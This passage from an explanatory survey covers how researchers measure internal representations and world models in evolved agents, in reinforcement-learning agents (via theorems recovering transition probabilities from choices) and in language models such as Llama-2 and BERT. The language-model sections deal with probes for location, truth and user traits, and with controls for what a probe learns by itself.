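Something similar could happen with the blocks. An agent might move left or right at random and remember only its last move. The block also moves left or right, and a sensor detects whether it has shifted relative to the agent. If the agent moved left and the sensor detects no shift, the block must have moved left too. R is 1 bit for the block's direction, although the memory concerns only the agent. The agent could use this memory to work out the direction, but R would be the same if no part of the agent ever combined the memory with the sensor reading.

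Such combinations are common in evolved agents. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, write the measure as R = I(E:M) − I(E:M:S), where the last term is the information that environment, memory and sensors all share. That term can be negative, and is −1 in the coin example. They report that it is mostly negative in their agents, so R is usually larger than I(E:M), the information the internal states carry by themselves.

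R also cannot identify errors. Marstaller and colleagues point out that representations in their sense, unlike sensor readings, can misrepresent. But a memory that is always wrong gets the same R score as one that is always right, and the same is true of mutual information.

The score also depends on which facts the experimenters include, and Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects their own bias about what matters. Suppose a unit records whether the block is approaching the agent or moving away. If the block's side and direction are independent and the sensors show neither, the unit carries a full bit about the two facts together but nothing about either one separately, because an approaching block could be on the left moving right or on the right moving left. Experimenters who scored the facts one at a time would conclude that the unit represented nothing, even though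 it might be the most useful unit in the agent.

Finally, a high R does not show that the agent uses the information in its internal states. If a camera holds a photograph of an unchanged room and someone covers the lens, the photograph carries information about the room that the chip no longer receives. R is then above 0, even if the camera never uses the photograph. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, note that an agent may represent an approaching threat and fail to respond, while another may do well from its sensors alone. They add that measuring R requires knowing the state of the environment as well as the agent's.

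They exploited this gap between having information and using it. In 128 runs of the block task, they rewarded Markov brains for high R as well as for correct catches and avoidances. These agents evolved faster and performed better in the end than agents rewarded for performance alone, although a reward for longer genomes helped even more. Normally, a mutation that improves an agent's memory without improving its behaviour can easily disappear by chance. The extra reward preserves it until another mutation allows the agent to use the memory.

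### Information split between units

Hintze and colleagues used R to map which internal units carried which facts. They compared Markov brains with two kinds of neural network. A simple recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) has extra components for retaining information. In a slightly different version of the block task, 154 of 400 runs produced perfect Markov brains, 130 perfect recurrent networks and 64 perfect LSTMs. That the recurrent networks succeeded counts against the earlier suggestion that units of this kind are poor at forming memories.

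To measure how "smeared" the information was, they added up the overlaps between each pair of facts in a unit, where the overlap is the smaller of the two amounts of information. A unit with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location has overlaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. A unit that carries only one fact scores 0. They also measured how far each fact was spread over different units. By both measures, Markov brains were the least smeared and recurrent networks the most.

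Markov brains also coped best when the experimenters replaced some sensor readings with random ones, and recurrent networks coped worst. Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make a network vulnerable to noise. The evidence is weak because the trend they report is a line through the averages for three kinds of network. Those networks also differ in how their units connect, what their units compute and how mutations affect them, and any of these differences could explain the result.

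A map of single units can also miss information that only a group of units carries. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021), Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest set of units that together predict a given fact. They began with a memory task in which Markov brains receive a stream of random bits and must reproduce the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. In 100 of 250 runs, a brain evolved that did this perfectly.

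One of these brains stored a bit in a form that could not be read from any single unit. Suppose the bit to remember is 1 and the next bit is 0. One unit stores 1 because the two bits differ, and another stores the second bit, 0. To recover the first bit, the brain checks whether the two stored values differ. They do, so the answer is 1. Because the bits are random, neither unit alone carries any information about the remembered bit, but together they carry all of it. Bohm and colleagues compare this to encryption with a one-time pad, in which a message is unreadable without its key. They found that such storage was not rare.

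They then examined Markov brains that caught and avoided blocks perfectly, in a version of the task with blocks of two, three and four squares. The brains had more information by the last quarter of the fall, when each agent had mostly settled on what to do, as expected if a brain gathers information while it watches a block. But for many of the facts, even all the memory units together did not carry full information. In the simplest brain, one memory unit set the direction of the motors, and if the brain had ever registered the block's size, it had lost that information by the last quarter.

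The sensors did not carry information about the block's size either. The agent had positioned itself so that a two-square block fell into its blind spot, and it had moved clear of the blocks it had to avoid, so all four sensors were off in both cases. The two cases differed in where the agent was relative to the block. Herbert had used its position in a similar way, reaching with its arm when it was still in front of a can. Bohm and colleagues suggest that an agent may store information in its surroundings in this way, or choose a movement and then forget the reasons for it. Anyone who measured R only at the end of the fall could wrongly conclude that the agent had never represented the block's size.

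*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) goes further by testing whether a network needs the units that a measurement picks out. In a network trained to classify numerals, the method identifies hidden units that pass on information about a particular numeral. Disabling those units destroyed the network's accuracy on that numeral. Beer could agree that the units matter but deny that this shows what they stand for, as he did when a connection was cut in his own agent. A more specific test would reverse an agent's memory of a block's direction and check whether the agent moves as it would for a block going the other way. Researchers have since run tests of this kind on trained networks, including one that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

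## Agents that pursue many goals: recovering a world model from their choices

Experimenters have to record an agent's internal states to calculate R, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, used only behaviour. They proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which here means estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A map of the environment's layout would not be enough. They also proved that an observer can recover these estimates by offering the agent goals and watching what it does first.

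### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability, written P_ss′(a). The agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer. Either counts as success, so the robot should choose whichever is more likely to work.

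The agent's policy involves no randomness, but it need not be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time. The definition assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

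### Either-or goals

Suppose a robot pushes a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number can recover it from the robot's choices. The robot has a green button and a red one. The observer tells it either to press green and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press red and then have the door open more than k times, and lets the robot choose which.

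The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can improve its chances only by pressing the right button, and it has to do that before it first pushes the door. The table shows its chances of success with each button.

| k | Green: at most k openings | Red: more than k openings | Perfect agent | Agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red | either |
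| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green | green |

The observer raises k one step at a time and notes when the robot switches from red to green. A perfect agent switches at k = 3, which it does only if the door's true probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the observer can estimate that probability as 0.3.

An agent with δ = 0.5 may press the worse button as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, which makes the estimate less certain. More pushes reduce this uncertainty, because the proportion of pushes that open the door becomes more predictable, and both buttons are acceptable at fewer values of k relative to the number of pushes. The observer can recover all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

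### How accurate the estimate is

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so a goal with N pushes has depth n = 2N + 1. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with p = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, which allow fifty pushes, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, when δ = 0, and √(0.5/50), or 0.10, when δ = 0.5. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still yield an estimate within 0.10 of the true probability if it keeps up that rate on goals of depth 501. The bound is loose for a perfect agent. Its switching point is always within one of the average number of openings, so fifty pushes give an estimate within 0.02.

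Rare events are easier to miss. If the door opens only once in a hundred pushes, it will probably stay shut for all fifty pushes. A perfect agent would then press green for every k, including zero, and so would an agent that believed the door was locked. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

### Agents that care only about the next step

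The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth one. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues studied an agent that is perfect at immediate goals, where success depends only on the next state. They proved that its choices do not constrain any transition probability.

Suppose such a robot wants the door open at the next step and can either push it or kick it. If it kicks, an observer can infer that kicking is at least as likely to work as pushing, but not how likely either is to work. Kicking might work nine times in ten and pushing once in ten, or neither might ever work.

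This helps explain why simple controllers can work without models. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, adds that the constant responses allowed by Conant and Ashby's theorem can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires coordinating many steps.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. Each agent took random actions, estimated the transition probabilities from the results, and used those estimates to choose actions for new goals. The recovery procedure had access only to the agents' choices. It used simpler either-or goals than the proof does, and an agent could meet each goal with a run of successes or a run of failures.

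For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.032 with goals of depth 100. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.156. Increasing the depth to 600 made almost no further difference for either group. This is probably because deeper goals let an observer recover an agent's own estimates more precisely but don't make those estimates more accurate, and the less experienced agents had worse estimates.

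The agents also violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth and with every amount of experience, they failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The method still worked, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, as agents became able to handle deeper goals with a low average failure rate.

This is good evidence that the method works despite uneven competence. Richens and colleagues gave all of these agents a model and a planner, so the result is no evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

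### Relaxing the assumptions

Keeping within the same failure rate on every goal is hard for an agent. One that does 99% as well as possible at each of a hundred steps may succeed overall only 37% as often as an optimal agent. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an imperfect agent bases its actions only on its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

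Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The observer must know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the check is better suited to auditing an agent than to learning about an unknown environment. They also proved that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The thermostat with the broken boiler raised a similar problem.

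Nayebi replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the either-or goals and allows the agent to choose at random. An observer can still learn from random choices if the two options differ enough. Suppose one button succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that presses the worse button 30% of the time succeeds 60% of the time, a fifth less often than if it always pressed the better one. If its average losses are smaller than that, it must usually press the better button when the difference is this large.

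*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a worst-case version for random policies, but only for δ below one half. An agent that chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin always succeeds half the time. No policy can do better than succeeding every time, so the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy is never more than one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door.

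Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives, are enough. The original proof uses goals with very many alternatives, because three openings in ten pushes can happen in 120 different orders. An observer could instead ask the agent for either one opening or a run of failures. With the sticking door, one opening has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.34 and four in a row 0.24. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures. From those two choices, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

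### When the agent cannot see the state

Cifuentes's theorem also covers environments in which the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it, because the goals still refer to the true states. A blindfolded robot told to push a certain door ten times will eventually do so if it wanders and pushes at random, and nothing penalises it for taking a long time. The only decision that matters is still which button to press, and that requires knowing how often the door opens. The robot may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, because if everything looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the environment.

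Nayebi takes the second approach, with goals about future observations. To succeed, the agent must have a memory that distinguishes pasts that call for clearly different predictions, but only where the goals test those differences. Success no longer guarantees that an observer can recover the true transition probabilities.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can see where it is but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories at that place depending on which environment it is in. This generalizes the argument about the robot that reaches a junction and whose charger may be to the east or the west.

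In the test environment, a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. The agent is given the arm it has to reach, but in half the cases its "up" and "down" actions are swapped. A network without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. A network that also received its last few positions and actions succeeded 88% of the time, and two recurrent networks succeeded 75% and 78% of the time.

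Yamin and colleagues then trained a probe to tell from each network's internal state whether the actions were swapped. When a network first arrived at the fork, the probe did no better than chance, since nothing had yet revealed the answer. After the network had entered an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory and 50% of the time for the one without. For one recurrent network, a second probe predicted where an action at the fork would lead with a 17% error rate, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. The networks needed to remember only one fact here, much as Herbert needed only to distinguish its way out from its way back.

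### Causes

The recovered probabilities describe what follows each action, but not always what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a light meter always change together. An agent with goals in that room needs to know only how its actions affect both. If someone might cover the meter, the agent also needs to know that the lamp changes the meter's reading and not the reverse.

Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues infer that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same one. Neither ability guarantees that the agent knows what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities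 generally don't determine this.

### What follows for Brooks

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to Brooks. They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that any agent that learns to handle long and varied tasks must also learn a model of the world.

The theorem does not apply to Allen or Herbert, which had narrow, built-in tasks and could not accept new goals. It also does not contradict Brooks's advice against a central model that every part consults, because it assumes nothing about how an agent is organised. It more strongly challenges his bet that the same approach would extend to human intelligence. Brooks's robots avoided storing facts by checking the world as they acted, but an agent with an either-or goal cannot do this, because it has to commit itself before it has tried the door. People often face such choices, and so does the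 maintenance robot, which has to decide whether to start a repair or look for an engineer before it knows how the repair will go.

Someone who thinks intelligence needs no representations could accept all of this, because the theorem proves only that an observer can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that any part of the agent stores those probabilities or uses them to plan.

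Suppose an engineer works out the better button for each value of k and gives the robot a look-up table that lists red for 0, 1 and 2, and green from 3 upwards. The observer can calculate the door's probability by comparing this robot's choices across different goals, as easily as with any other robot. But the table contains only the names of buttons, and the robot never calculates or consults a probability.

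Like any look-up table, the list doesn't help with goals that aren't on it. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real agent could store an answer for each. An agent that handled a large and unfamiliar selection of goals would more plausibly store compact information about the door and work out its answers from that. This is a good reason to suspect a representation, but it comes from limits on memory, not from the theorem, whose proof requires competence at only a small set of goals.

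Richens and colleagues add that any sufficiently capable network must encode the model in its activations, since the activations determine its choices. But while a network pursues one goal, its activations need only determine one choice, and the probability may appear only when someone compares many choices. The network as a whole must contain the information, but perhaps only in its weights, so a probe that reads the activations from one run could miss it.

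Recovering the model from choices avoids one weakness of probes, which is that a trained probe might itself have learned the answer. But it can underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent with an accurate model and a poor planner would make bad choices, and the observer would recover bad estimates from them. To find out whether an agent uses its model, researchers still have to change something inside it, although Richens and colleagues suspect that such tests are circular.

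### Policies and world models in current robots

People who build robots and other agents still disagree about whether to train a world model explicitly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes three approaches.

The first approach is to learn a policy directly. RT-2 and OpenVLA, for example, start from a network trained on images and text, and learn to imitate the actions in recorded robot demonstrations. They are not trained to predict what their actions will do. This approach needs demonstrations of many different situations, and small mistakes can take the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered. A robot that learns only by imitation has no way to become better than its examples.

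The second approach is to learn to predict what will happen next. Systems in the Dreamer family predict the results of actions in a compressed internal code and practise on imagined sequences. V-JEPA learns from video with no record of actions, so it can use far more training material. But a robot can't use a model trained only on such video to work out which action would bring about the future it predicts. A robot that plans with an inaccurate model may also choose actions that work only in the model.

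The third approach trains one system to predict both actions and future observations. Zhu points out that predicting video gives a network much more to learn from. A robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, while a camera image contains hundreds of thousands.

The theorem does not settle whether it is better to build an explicit world model or to train a policy directly. Richens and colleagues take it as a reason to build explicit models, since any general agent will have to learn one anyway. But it could also be a reason to train a policy directly, because a builder who managed to make that policy broadly competent would get a world model too. The choice then depends on which method learns more from the available data.

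It also depends on whether the robot needs its predictions while it acts. Fast-WAM, a system of the third kind, learns to predict future video frames during training but can choose actions without generating any. Zhu reports that it performs competitively with systems that predict frames while acting, and suggests that learning to predict may help mainly by giving the network useful internal representations.

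## Places, truth and user traits read from inside language models

A language model learns from text alone. Given the beginning of a passage, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Researchers disagree about whether such a system learns anything about the world, or only which words tend to go together. Offering the model bets won't settle this because, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, it cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. But experimenters can read and change every number inside the model, so many use probes.

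### Reading coordinates from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models made by Meta. Their main dataset contained the names of 39,585 places, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea, with their latitudes and longitudes. They made similar datasets for the United States and New York City, and three more with dates instead of coordinates, such as the year a historical figure died. The map would be a world model only in the sense of a layout, since it doesn't show how the world changes.

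A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of activations. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and recorded the list for the name's last token, which has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. Their probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a latitude, then uses a second set of weights to get a longitude. Training finds the weights W that minimise

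‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A is a table with one row of activations for each place, and Y contains the true coordinates, so the first term is the total squared error. The second term, scaled by λ, penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

They scored the probe on places it had not trained on. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average location scores 0. At a layer 60% of the way through the network, the score for world places was 0.88 with the smallest model (7 billion weights) and 0.91 with the largest (70 billion). If the latitudes had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, a score of 0.91 would mean a typical error in latitude of about 7.5 degrees, or 830 kilometres. For places within New York City, the scores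 were only 0.22 and 0.36.

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before naming it made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score. A more flexible probe with 256 hidden units scored 0.93 for world places with the largest model, hardly better than the simple probe. Gurnee and Tegmark take this small difference as strong evidence that the model encodes location linearly, or at least that a weighted sum is enough to read it.

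### What the probe learns for itself

A probe is trained on the right answers, so it may learn a task that the network itself does not do. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model, using 45 possible tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Nothing in ELMo could reflect the random tags, so a probe that did well on this control task must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

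A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags. Selectivity can also change which part of a network looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

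*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to the design of this one. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which makes the task unlike one in natural language.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they worry a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored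 higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Hewitt and Liang's random-label control would reveal little about the place probe. The words they used recur in the training and test text, but the test places are new to the probe, so memorising random coordinates for the training places would not help it predict the test ones. The probe could supply the geography in another way, as Gurnee and Tegmark recognised. If the model registers only which country a place is in, the probe could learn to predict a latitude of 47 degrees for anything in France and 0 for anything in Kenya. It would put both Lille and Marseille in the middle of France and still score well, although the locations of the countries would be stored in the probe rather than the model.

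Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data and then used the probe to locate places there. For each place, they measured error as the proportion of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. With the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own layout of places, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that features for regions that cross national borders could also explain the result.

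### What the text already gives away

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes a property. But a selective probe may find only what was already obvious from the text. About a quarter of the world places had names that included a state or province, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe that relied on the word "Iowa" would predict real coordinates well and random ones badly, so it would look selective.

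Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score anyone could get from a chosen simple description of the input, without using the model. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. If T is the target and O is the simple description,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

This is the share of the variation in T that disappears, on average, once O is known. The ceiling has the same definition, with the full input in place of O. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

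U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For place names, Garg's simple description was a count of every sequence of two to four characters in the name. A predictor trained on these counts scored 0.61 for world places. Nobody can calculate the ceiling, so Garg set it to 1. The probe on the smallest Llama-2 scored 0.88, so it recovered (0.88 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.7 of the headroom.

| Target | Floor from spelling | Probe score, 7B / 70B model | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B model |
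|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Spelling explains much of the probe's score on world places but far from all of it, so the claim about them holds up. In New York City, names often contain a borough or a number, and counting characters predicts location about as well as the probe on the largest model and better than the probe on the smallest, so the evidence doesn't support the claim there. A probe can do worse than character counts because a layer's activations need not preserve every detail of the spelling. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models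 might form detailed maps of single cities, because the largest model had its best relative result on New York. Garg replies that larger models may just make better use of the same clues in the names. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole borough out of training, the error was 0.43, not far from chance.

These shares are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes them too low, but a better way of predicting location from spelling would raise the floor and reduce them. A high floor means that this score is no evidence that a model has a map of New York, though the model could still have one.

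A ceiling is more useful when researchers can calculate it. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The right weights depend partly on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer. On data unlike the training data, the probe's score for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the answer. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the headroom between them was 0.78 before and 0.82 after. The lower score therefore does not show that the network's representation got worse.

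Garg also re-examined probes on a network trained on Othello and probes for the traits of a chatbot's users. The Othello verdict depended on how the probe labelled the discs. For user traits, Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama-2 chat model with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Their conversations came from language models playing users with a given trait, so the trait tended to show in the wording. Garg's predictor, which used only words and character sequences, matched the probe at 0.98 for age. It scored 0.92 for gender (the probe scored 0.94), 0.97 for education (0.96) and 0.96 for socioeconomic status (0.97). All four differences were within the margin of error.

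The predictor had partly learned one model's writing style rather than traits of the user. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. The chat model may still represent its users, but to find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the trait.

### Truth, and what would count as a belief

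Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent truth along a direction, meaning that a single weighted sum of activations separates true statements from false ones. Garg found that the best evidence for this claim comes from training a probe on one subject and testing it on another, because clues in the wording do not carry over. A predictor that uses only wording is at least 97% accurate on statements comparing two numbers, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on those statements is weak evidence. But probes trained on number comparisons also got 97% of statements about Spanish translations right, while the wording predictor got 49%. Probes trained on statements about cities and the negations of those statements got 96% or 99% of negated translation statements right, depending on the model, while the wording predictor got 50%.

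Other transfers failed. With a 13-billion-weight model, a probe trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" was right only 7% of the time on "x is smaller than y", far worse than guessing. The probe had probably detected something that goes with truth in the first set and with falsehood in the second, such as x being the larger number. With the 70-billion-weight model, a probe trained and tested the same way was right 55% of the time.

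Even a probe that reliably separates true from false may not have found what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and do not change when someone rephrases a statement.
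- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, in producing its output.

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negations. A deeper difficulty is that the training statements have to be settled facts, which the scientific community also accepts and people can easily check online. On such statements, a probe for scientific acceptance would give the same results as a probe for truth. Their results would differ only on disputed questions, where there are no agreed answers to check them against.

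An observer can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that assigns a high probability to an even number should assign a low probability to an odd one. Burns and colleagues built a probe on this idea, but it failed when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on negations. They think it failed because many things besides belief are coherent, including what is true in some imaginary world.

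Marks and Tegmark found different directions for positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein cite as weak evidence against a single truth direction. The successful transfer from numbers to translations supports at least partial uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity standard is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, and they would then say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

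Use is the hardest standard to test. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations from the "true" side of their direction to the "false" side and checked whether the model labelled statements differently. But beliefs should affect much more than answers to true-or-false questions. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, an experimenter would reverse the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and see whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. The expected effect of such a change is often unclear, because accurate beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for telling the truth. Researchers have no comprehensive test of use, so the evidence so far supports calling these states at most partly belief-like.

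### Information that a network has but does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that networks can carry information that is useless for their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help, but a probe could still recover it from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on a normal mixture of tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still nearly equal and above chance.

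In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to test directly whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe to read a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

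| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's predictions clearly depended on part of speech. Supplying the correct tags again and retraining the last stage restored the predictions, so the erasure had not destroyed too much else. Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe could read that information well. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the method removed 738 directions, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage.

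In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When it had to guess a hidden word, as in its training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT makes at most slight use of phrase boundaries at that stage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the model uses information about place and time. They found single units in Llama-2 whose activations tracked location or date. When they fixed one of the location units at zero, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" at the end of a statement that Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Setting a date unit to different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. The units do affect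 the output, but one that helps predict "Europe" may register only the region a place is in, rather than its position, so it remains open whether the model uses anything like a map.

### Readable before it affects behaviour

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied the point in training at which readable information starts to affect a model's answers. Xun used Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training, and tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight stages between step 1,000 and step 143,000. The four kinds of task were all controlled contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues or a strong prior expectation to overcome.

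At each stage, Xun used a linear probe to try to read the target from the activations, and compared the probe's success with how well the model's output distinguished the cases. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations to see whether this moved the output towards the answer more than adding random directions of the same size did.

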